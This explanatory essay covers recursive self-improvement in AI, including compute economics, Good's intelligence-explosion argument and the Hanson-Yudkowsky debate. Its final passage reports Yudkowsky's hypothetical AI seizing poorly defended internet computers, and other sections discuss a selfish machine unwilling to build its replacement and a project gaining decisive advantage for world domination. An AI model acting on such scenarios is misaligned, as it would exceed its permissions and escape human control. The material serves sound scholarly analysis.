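# Recursive self-improvement in networked AI systems and the competition for computing power

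## What a self-improvement loop is and why it needs computing power

A self-improvement loop is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce the next ones. Most of the literature calls this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea is older than the name. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in work from 2001 and 2008, and may have coined it.

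People use the term for very different things. If it means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it covers almost every technology, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Machine tools, for example, help to make other machine tools. At the other extreme, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. That definition excludes everything observed so far. A definition that requires a loop but doesn't specify how much of the work people do covers the cases that researchers study.

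A few more terms are necessary. A model is a trained neural network, in practice a large file of numbers. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, and many agents can run on the same model. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide an agent into its model and its harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model. They use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and selects changes, and they write one turn of the loop, in slightly simplified notation, as

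$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k, F_k)$$

where $X_k$ is the thing under revision at version $k$, $F_k$ is the feedback on how well it did, and $I_k$ is the improver. In ordinary optimisation $X$ gets better and $I$ stays as it was. The loop is recursive in the strict sense only if $I$ gets better as well, and Liu and colleagues warn that this does not follow automatically: an agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at producing further improvements.

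### Four cases that share the name

The oldest case is a program that edits its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite will help. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces today's self-editing coding agents back to that design, though the modern systems use tests instead of proofs. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks a parent from the archive, and a model reads the log of a task the parent attempted and proposes a change. The parent then edits the agent code to make that change, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, as *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) explains. The edits change the harness, which is the code around the model, but not the model itself, and this presumably limits how far this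 kind of improvement can go.

A model can also help to build its successor. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not measure the gain on a real training run. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on.

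The third case is a population of agents that improve each other. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a system called Group-Evolving Agents, in which several parent agents share their task records and past self-modifications before any of them proposes a new change. Other populations work together on a product separate from the agents themselves. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked on one problem for nearly 12 days with no assigned tasks and no central planner. They published 1,703 contributions to a common record, and the best method drew on a lineage of 145 of them. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents passed trained models back and forth, and 28 of the 32 models evaluated late in the run built on training by all four. The Agora agents, however, were improving a small language model that none of them ran on. Such work becomes a self-improvement loop only when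 somebody uses the results in the next generation of agents.

Finally, a company's staff and models can do the work together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People there still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. The loop includes budgets, code review and hardware as well as models. Outsiders have tried to measure this kind of loop too. According to Salvaggio's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at about twice the earlier pace.

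In 2026, self-editing programs, populations of research agents and companies of this mixed kind all exist. Models help build their successors, but none does the whole job alone. Anthropic writes of that stage, "We are not there yet." Published research is even more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside test, with a person auditing the outcome.

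### Three kinds of compute

All four cases use computing power, or compute, which people measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open-source project autoresearch shows the basic cycle on a small scale. According to the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*, an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. This allows at most twelve tests an hour.

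In a large company, the same cycle uses three kinds of compute. An agent reads the logs of earlier runs and suggests a different schedule for how fast the model should learn. Its reading, reasoning and coding take inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. The company then trains a small model with the new schedule to see if it helps, which takes experimental compute. If the small model does better, the company uses the schedule to train the next large model it intends to release, which takes training compute. OpenAI describes its own research in much the same order, from designing an improvement through testing it at scale to what it calls a core training run.

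Research agents and customers using finished models draw on the same supply of inference compute. The research share is no longer small. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges outside customers.

Experiments can take much longer than autoresearch's five minutes. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), training a model with 486 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 8 billion tokens (fragments of text) takes about 45 hours on a single B200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of automated research and found that 70 per cent of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43 per cent did from the sixth round on. If those rates held for tests of 45 chip-hours, each useful change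 would take about 64 chip-hours early in a project and 105 later. An agent that can predict which ideas will fail therefore saves experimental compute, though it uses some extra inference compute to think.

The whole effort mostly improves algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

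### Software copies, chips do not

When an agent finds an improvement, its owner can send the new version to every machine on a network, meaning a set of linked computers that can exchange programs, models and results. Each extra copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the others. Programs can share a chip by taking turns or splitting its capacity, but the time one program uses is unavailable to the rest. Economists call goods like the software non-rival and goods like chip-hours rival, and most effects of self-improvement in a network depend on this difference.

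Take an owner with 1,000 chips that run 100 agents, ten chips to an agent. One of the agents finds an update that lets each agent do the same work on five chips. Within minutes the update is on every machine, and the 100 agents now occupy 500 chips. The owner can start another 100 agents, for 200 in all. Or the owner can stay at 100 agents and give the 500 free chips to experiments, or rent the spare time to somebody else. Mixtures are possible as well, so long as they satisfy

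$$5a + e + s = 1{,}000$$

where $a$ is the number of agents, $e$ the number of chips for experiments and $s$ the number rented out. Every additional agent costs five chips that could have run tests or earned rent.

The choice affects the next turn of the loop. Five hundred chips supply 12,000 chip-hours a day, enough for about 266 experiments that take 45 chip-hours each, if the chips are of the same type. An owner who increases the number of agents to 200 gets twice as many proposals but has no chips left to test them. Renting out the spare time brings in money, which may buy more chips later, but produces no research today.

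If experiments then produce a second update that again halves the number of chips each agent needs, the same 1,000 chips could run 400 agents. After $n$ halvings they could run $100 \times 2^n$. Because each improvement multiplies what the existing chips can do, the same update is worth more to an owner with more chips. A rival with 2,000 chips and the original software runs 200 agents, and copying the first update would let it run 400. That is a gain of 200 agents, compared with 100 for the first owner. With both owners using the same software, the rival would still have twice as many chips.

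Developers also have a reason to keep improvements secret, because an improvement that is easy to copy is an advantage only while competitors lack it. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said this was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Companies already do this arithmetic with real chips. In a November 2026 investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the compute needed to train a model. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that once took 100 units of compute to train takes 25, or the company can use all 100 units to train a better model that would previously have needed 400. Brown multiplied physical capacity by all these multipliers to get what he called total effective compute.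 He was making a sales pitch, but his logic is the same as in the example of the 1,000 chips.

The little direct evidence available suggests that computing power saved through efficiency gains is used for more work. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents tuned the training of a small language model within a fixed time limit. When one change made training faster, the agents used the saved time in later proposals to train the model on more text, and its score went up. Anthropic expects compute to remain a limit even in a fully closed loop, where people no longer do any of the work. The supply of compute and the speed at which AI systems discover efficiencies would then determine the loop's pace.

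### Where the competition occurs

Inside a company, customers, experiments and the next large model compete for the same chips, as do rival research projects. Chips can move readily between projects, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. The company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

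A self-improvement loop searches for a better agent or model by producing several rival versions, called variants, and testing them to find the best one takes compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tests each new variant on 10 tasks. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, it tests the variant on another 50 or 60, depending on the benchmark, only if the variant scores above a threshold. A good variant may therefore miss the further tests because of bad luck on the first 10.

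Agents that choose their own work can also compete directly for compute. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes some ten thousand research agents that share a single pool of credit, counted in dollars of compute. A few hundred lead agents write proposals, a panel of three AI judges scores them, and the best-ranked receive grants. Around 150 proposals led to a few tens of projects. One group of agents reported a training method that reaches the same quality with about 30 per cent less compute, but other groups that tested the claim did not all agree. A human governor decides how much credit the pool holds, so the agents compete under one owner. Agents with different owners have no common governor and would have to buy, trade or bargain for chip-hours.

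Companies compete for chips, and better software can ease this constraint a little by letting a company use more kinds of them. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on four families of chips, each needing its own specialised code. Brown said in the video that Willison transcribed that adding a new family used to occupy dozens of engineers for months. In 2026 Anthropic assigned its Mythos model to move Claude to AMD's chips, and Mythos had Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help.

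## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's 1965 paper is the usual starting point for this subject, but Alan Turing had part of the idea earlier. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he proposed machines that would store memories, index their experiences and learn through a kind of schooling. He thought they could become sharper by talking to each other and would eventually overtake people's "feeble powers".

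Good's version relied on design instead of conversation. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research report for IBM, that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Borrowing another image from nuclear physics, he wrote that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones".

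Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested a route that started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it about its own workings, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" progress he meant progress far faster than any science had ever made, but not infinite growth.

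### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes up a few sentences. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
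2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so can each one after it.
5. After enough rounds, machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

In the famous passage only the word "explosion" stands for the fourth step, and most of the later dispute is about that step.

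Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes the full sentence. The condition concerns whether people could safely stop inventing once the explosion had begun, and the explosion itself does not depend on it.

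In the introduction to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good predicts that the first machine will use "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he doesn't guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, would use. He estimated that computers would send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). He still thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. In 1962 he had started his cost estimate from the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, then added that faster components might make the figure too high.

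Good's dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. These errors don't refute his argument, which is about what would follow once the machine existed. He did better on the hardware, since the leading models of 2026 are artificial neural networks that run in parallel on large numbers of chips.

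### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument so that critics can challenge each premise separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades), and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters".

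Good's reasoning supports the third premise, and there Chalmers identifies the assumption that does most of the work. He calls it the proportionality thesis: a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let $G$ measure the relevant ability, let $\text{AI}_0$ be the human designers, and let $\delta$ be the ratio by which the first machine exceeds them. If the thesis holds, every machine can exceed its own designer by at least the same ratio, and after $n$ generations

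$$G(\text{AI}_n) \ge \delta^{\,n}\, G(\text{AI}_0)$$

If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 generations, in one line of machines that people can start.

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, because people or machines may not want to build a successor or may actively stop others from building one. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. He treats two other obstacles separately because they would make the premises false or uninteresting. The ability to design better designers may stop growing, or it may grow without improving the other abilities people care about.

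A shortage of chips looks like a situational defeater. But Chalmers concedes that the line between a situational defeater and a lack of ability is blurred, since one could also say that a machine without the resources to build its successor never had the ability to build it. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something like energy, but he expected energy to last for many generations of machines.

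### Whether people can build the first machine

Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking human-level AI is possible. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to produce it faster. Philosophers have objected that the brain does something no computer can do, or that a simulation would not really understand anything. Chalmers answers that nothing in the argument requires a conventional computer, and that only behaviour matters here, because a machine with no inner life would still start the loop if it designed better machines.

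People might also build AI that reaches human level and get no further. In 1962 Good thought the odds were against such a ceiling, but added that if it existed, the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses. Chalmers thinks the answer depends on the method used. Simulating a brain more exactly would not make it more intelligent, so that route could stall, but engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm. Today's models came from machine learning, and developers have kept improving the method, which favours his view.

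In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the claims about what would happen after that.

### Whether the machine can improve on itself

Designing machines takes intellect, but Good's definition compares the machine with a single person, "any man however clever", whereas thousands of people build a modern AI system. A machine could outdo every individual at every task and still be a worse designer than those thousands working together. The third step follows only if the machine surpasses its designers as a group.

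The natural reply is that the machine could be copied. Ten thousand copies of a machine that outperforms any one engineer would probably outperform ten thousand engineers. This repairs the argument, but it adds the number of machines, which appears in none of Good's premises, and every copy needs hardware to run on.

Design also takes testing, which intellect shortens only in part. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a designer who faces a pool of ideas, of which a share $r$ would work. With probability $\beta$ the designer picks the best idea, and otherwise picks one at random. Every test takes the same time. Luck alone would make a share $r$ of the tests succeed, and skill in choosing rescues a fraction $\beta$ of the rest, so the chance that a test finds a useful idea is

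$$p(\beta) = r + (1-r)\,\beta$$

A skilled designer finds useful ideas faster than a less skilled one by a factor equal to the ratio of their values of $p$.

If one idea in ten works, a designer with $\beta = 0.9$ is 4.8 times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$. The same logic applies to the automated research that Ji and Ding examined, where 43 per cent of changes helped from the sixth round on. With the same number of tests, an agent that never chose a bad change would have made at most 2.3 times as many useful changes.

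The limit arises because intelligence in the model only selects from a given pool of ideas. A better designer might also think of more valuable ideas that nobody else would have put in the pool, or might devise cheaper tests. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. In his simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain and 9.4 in a digital one, mostly because he set each physical test to take a hundred times as long. AI research is largely digital, though its larger experiments are slow.

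Good noticed in 1962 that motive could also be an obstacle, since a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers adds that a single machine that strongly valued creating better ones might be enough to overcome this reluctance, but perhaps only if it came first, because other advanced machines that already existed might block it.

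### Whether the step repeats

Even if the machine does all the design work, each improvement may be harder than the last. Suppose each new machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the one before. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third 27, so progress slows down. If each improvement took only 50% more work than the one before, the three would take 12, 9 and just under 7 months.

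Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He imagines a 10 per cent gain that leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine in that series is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original designers. Repeating the fourth premise therefore leads to the fifth only if the gains do not shrink like this.

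He thinks a 10 per cent rise in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent in the next generation. He gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer although his design ability was only a little greater than that of an average person, who would design nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot support a claim about growth that has to continue through many generations. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one. Thorstad is right on both points. In *New report*, his announcement of a paper on the economics of the explosion, Yudkowsky offers different evidence. He argues that human ancestors kept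 evolving larger brains, which suggests that the returns to larger brains were rising. But those returns were in survival and reproduction, which are far removed from the ability to design brains.

Thorstad also argues directly that growth should slow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He expects the difficulty to remain whoever does the research, because it lies in the problems themselves. He also points to bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the other tenth cannot speed up, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold.

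The chip figures can also be read in favour of Good's argument. During that 18-fold decline in research productivity, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put in far more labour and capital. In a self-improvement loop, the AI systems supply the labour themselves, so it could grow faster than the difficulty of further improvement. Capital is harder for them to supply. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* takes falling research productivity as strong evidence against explosive growth, but also reports Erdil and Besiroglu's reply that growth can still be self-reinforcing if returns to research diminish slowly enough.

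How fast intelligence must grow depends on what the argument is meant to prove. Thorstad points out that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for what most writers call an explosion. That rate would satisfy Chalmers, who asked only for "within decades". Stronger versions, in which intelligence approaches infinity within months, need much stronger support. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

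His claim that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" goes further than his evidence. Falling productivity, bottlenecks and physical limits make it unsafe to assume proportional gains over many generations. But the fifth premise requires only that the gains last until machines are far ahead of people, and these obstacles do not rule that out.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

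Good and Chalmers both write as if a machine had a level of intelligence that could be compared with a person's. Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, especially one that applies to both machines and people.

Chalmers replies that the argument can do without intelligence if there is some ability $G$ that raises the ability to create systems with more $G$, and some other ability $H$ that people care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. For example, $G$ might be programming and $H$ scientific reasoning. Nothing guarantees that $H$ will rise with $G$, since a machine could become ever better at programming without becoming wiser. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that a machine that is great at design but lacks some ability may still be able to build another machine that has it.

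Salvaggio applies this objection to current systems. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training that rewards a model when a program can verify its answer, and he sees no reason to assume that other abilities will improve as well. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The papers' own authors then graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

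That result matters for $G$ as well as $H$. If designing better AI takes judgement about what to try, programming skill alone will not keep improving itself. But much of AI design can be checked, since we can measure whether a change makes training faster. A self-improvement loop might therefore make some progress on narrow abilities, then stall at questions that no program can grade.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Critics face the same problem. Thorstad reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, and one of his examples is chess Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating means exponential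 growth in the odds against a fixed opponent.

Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. Algorithmic efficiency is one candidate. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain over seven years, which would be a doubling about every nine months if the pace were steady. But this doesn't establish how much more intelligent a machine developers could build with the computing power they save.

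### How many machines, and on whose hardware

Good's five steps apply equally to one machine or a million. In 1962 he expected advanced machines to communicate so closely that whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. None of this appears in the 1965 argument, and later writers disagree about whether the explosion would occur inside one system or across many.

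Good's premises also leave open who gets the hardware. Suppose a machine uses all its owner's chips and designs a successor of the same size. The owner can switch off the designer, run both at half speed, or find more chips. If there are two owners, one may have the better design but too few chips to run it widely, while the other has spare chips but only an inferior machine to run on them. Good's remedy for the selfish machine, letting it grow larger, has the same difficulty because somebody has to supply the extra hardware and may have another use for it.

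## One machine or a network: where later writers placed the loop

Many writers after Good pictured the loop inside a single program. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoted in Yampolskiy (2015), expected rapid progress once a machine could improve "both itself and its model of itself". In 2001 Yudkowsky gave the name "seed AI" to a program built to understand and rewrite its own design. It could start well below human ability as long as it was good enough at that task.

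The other possibility is that many systems improve together. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) allowed for both in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might get there alone, a large network might "wake up" along with its users, people might work so closely with computers that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought networks and human–computer teams were very likely easier routes than pure AI, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. Relying partly on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

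Vinge never explained how a network would wake up. Yudkowsky later complained that half his interviewers asked whether the internet would become intelligent once it was big enough. He saw such hopes as a way to avoid working out what intelligence is. Vinge's idea of human–computer teams has held up better. The AI companies of 2026, where staff set priorities and models do much of the work, look more like those teams than like a seed AI.

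### Whether a machine gains more by trading

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether any mind can improve itself without limit. He conceded that the record was poor. Eurisko, a self-improving program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, worked well at first and then stalled. In Hall's account, chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, and a single person has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community has neither limit and can keep improving indefinitely. Hall concluded that human-level AI would be enough for unlimited self-improvement, because engineers could then build a single machine that emulates the whole community.

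In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall calculated how a single AI of human ability should use its time. He assumed that about 30,000 researchers were improving AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips. On that assumption, the AI would improve itself by about 0.002 per cent a year, so it would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

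Hall thought the size the AI would need to reach before it could stop trading would keep increasing. As the AI got better at designing chips, so would Intel, which could use AI too. He claimed that this would hold even if the AI reinvested everything it earned and 300 researchers could do the work of the 30,000.

Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on running 30,000 copies of the AI. If hardware and software both improved at the pace of Moore's law, after ten years the copies would do the work of about 5 billion people. He regarded this growth rate, a factor of 3.3 a year or a doubling every seven months, as an upper limit.

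A lone AI gains from trade because almost all progress happens elsewhere. The second calculation weakens the first because a company that owned all 30,000 copies would do most of the research itself and have much less to buy. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states more generally that self-improvement gives a compounding lead only if it is faster than any improvement the AI could get by trading with the wider economy. Hall showed that trade is better for one worker, which leaves open whether it is better for an owner with a large share of the world's research.

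### Hanson: thousands of small improvements

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's ability. Unlike most critics, who doubted that the rise would be fast, Hanson mainly doubted that it would be local, meaning inside one system or project. He thought economic growth might well become a hundred or a thousand times faster within the next century, probably after people learned to copy human minds into computers, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

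Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and lowers its costs so much that it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools for building better tools, and he understood what they would look like long before most people did. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

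Hanson argued that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, arguing that New York works well because people got many details right, and that no theory of cities would let a planner suddenly build a vastly better one.

If improvements are small and numerous, a leader can't easily keep them all. Hanson thought that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because almost nothing humans learned could pass to chimpanzees. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, since their neighbours could copy them. He expected improvements to spread between AI projects in the same way, especially if the projects shared technical standards. The projects would also depend on suppliers, who would share in a winner's gains. Yudkowsky attributed to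 him a future in which each AI specialises in particular jobs and trades knowledge and skills with the others.

By the end of the debate, Hanson had reduced the disagreement to whether AIs improve mostly through content or architecture. Content is the many small parts of a system that developers can add or swap separately, and architecture is the system's basic design. If content matters most, developers with common standards can trade it, and it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. A local explosion would therefore need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights, and Hanson saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

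He took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which he rounded to sixty doublings. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by only about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He expected that it would take some years to push an AI to a critical point, and that the AI would then grow by another two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, with more growth after that.

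Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. If both men were measuring the same thing, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to bring the AI to the stage where Yudkowsky expected it to start building its own advanced technology. The numbers are therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than Hanson suggested, but they don't show whether one project could find twenty such insights quickly.

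### Yudkowsky: insights that stay where they arise

Yudkowsky believed that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insight. He also thought that improvements would be hard to trade. In 2008 a developer could reuse another project's raw data but could rarely reuse what its program had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it. Even with identical code, they need a special language to exchange what they have learned, and the exchange is much harder if their designs differ.

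The same barrier applies to changes in code, since an AI can alter its own program more easily than it can make the alteration fit another AI's. An AI that could translate such changes for a differently built AI would have to understand AI theory. But Yudkowsky expected this understanding to set off the explosion, so trade between AIs would probably come too late to spread the benefits.

He also doubted that a crowd of minds could match one better mind. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human. People work in groups because they can't merge into one bigger brain, and they have to communicate through words, which is slow. An AI could instead use extra hardware to think as one larger mind.

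Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a standard. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, for example, once seemed like reasonable designs. He argued that researchers neglect compatibility because they would rather write papers, but companies with customers can't ignore it. He also thought that no AI would get far unless it inherited much of what people already know.

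Yudkowsky's position had shifted a little by *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which starts with a puzzle. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most should keep pulling away from the rest. Yet China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, could not catch up with humans by importing their genes. Whether a leader keeps pulling away therefore depends on whether its improvements can spread to the followers.

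He then describes two extremes. In the local one, a few projects publish little and write code that nobody else can use, until one of them finds an algorithm that makes each of its improvements lead to more. In the distributed one, which he calls global, many similar AIs exchange code, and those that fall behind catch up easily. An AI there earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as Stephen King sells his novels and uses the money to buy other people's books.

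Even a short lead can matter if growth is fast enough. Suppose two projects each double their capability every $D$ days, and one is $T$ days behind the other. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

$$L = 2^{T/D}$$

If capability doubles once a year, a seven-day lead makes the leader about 1.3 per cent more capable than the follower. If capability doubles every day, the same lead makes the leader 128 times as capable, even if the follower copies everything a week later. Copying keeps the lag $T$ short, which helps Hanson's case, while Yudkowsky's case depends on the doubling time $D$ becoming very small.

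Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor shows how $D$ could shrink. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same ratio would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. An AI that can use each gain at once, without waiting for new chip factories, would be closer to the reaction without the delay.

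In 2013 he still leaned towards a local explosion, mainly because he expected very high returns from self-improvement. By then he gave less weight to incompatible designs. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this, together with Hanson's argument, had shifted him "significantly" towards taking the distributed case seriously. This concession left his case depending mostly on speed, for which he had no direct evidence.

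People might lose out in either case. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could exchange improvements, but nobody can install them in a human brain. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to threaten those institutions by getting rid of people.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two outcomes of an intelligence explosion, one with a single dominant power, which he calls a singleton, and one with several powers. A project could establish a singleton if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thinks this is more likely in a fast takeoff, because the first project's explosion might be over before a rival a few months behind had started its own. A distributed explosion might still end in a singleton, since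 several powers could later agree to act as one.

### One buyer of chips, or a market

In Yudkowsky's local explosion, the AI suddenly acquires more hardware. In one of his 2008 examples, an AI running on a thousand processors has already identified the changes to make to itself, but making them would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. It could also get more hardware legally, by finding a product in such demand that using half of its rented computing power to supply it would cover the rent on all of it.

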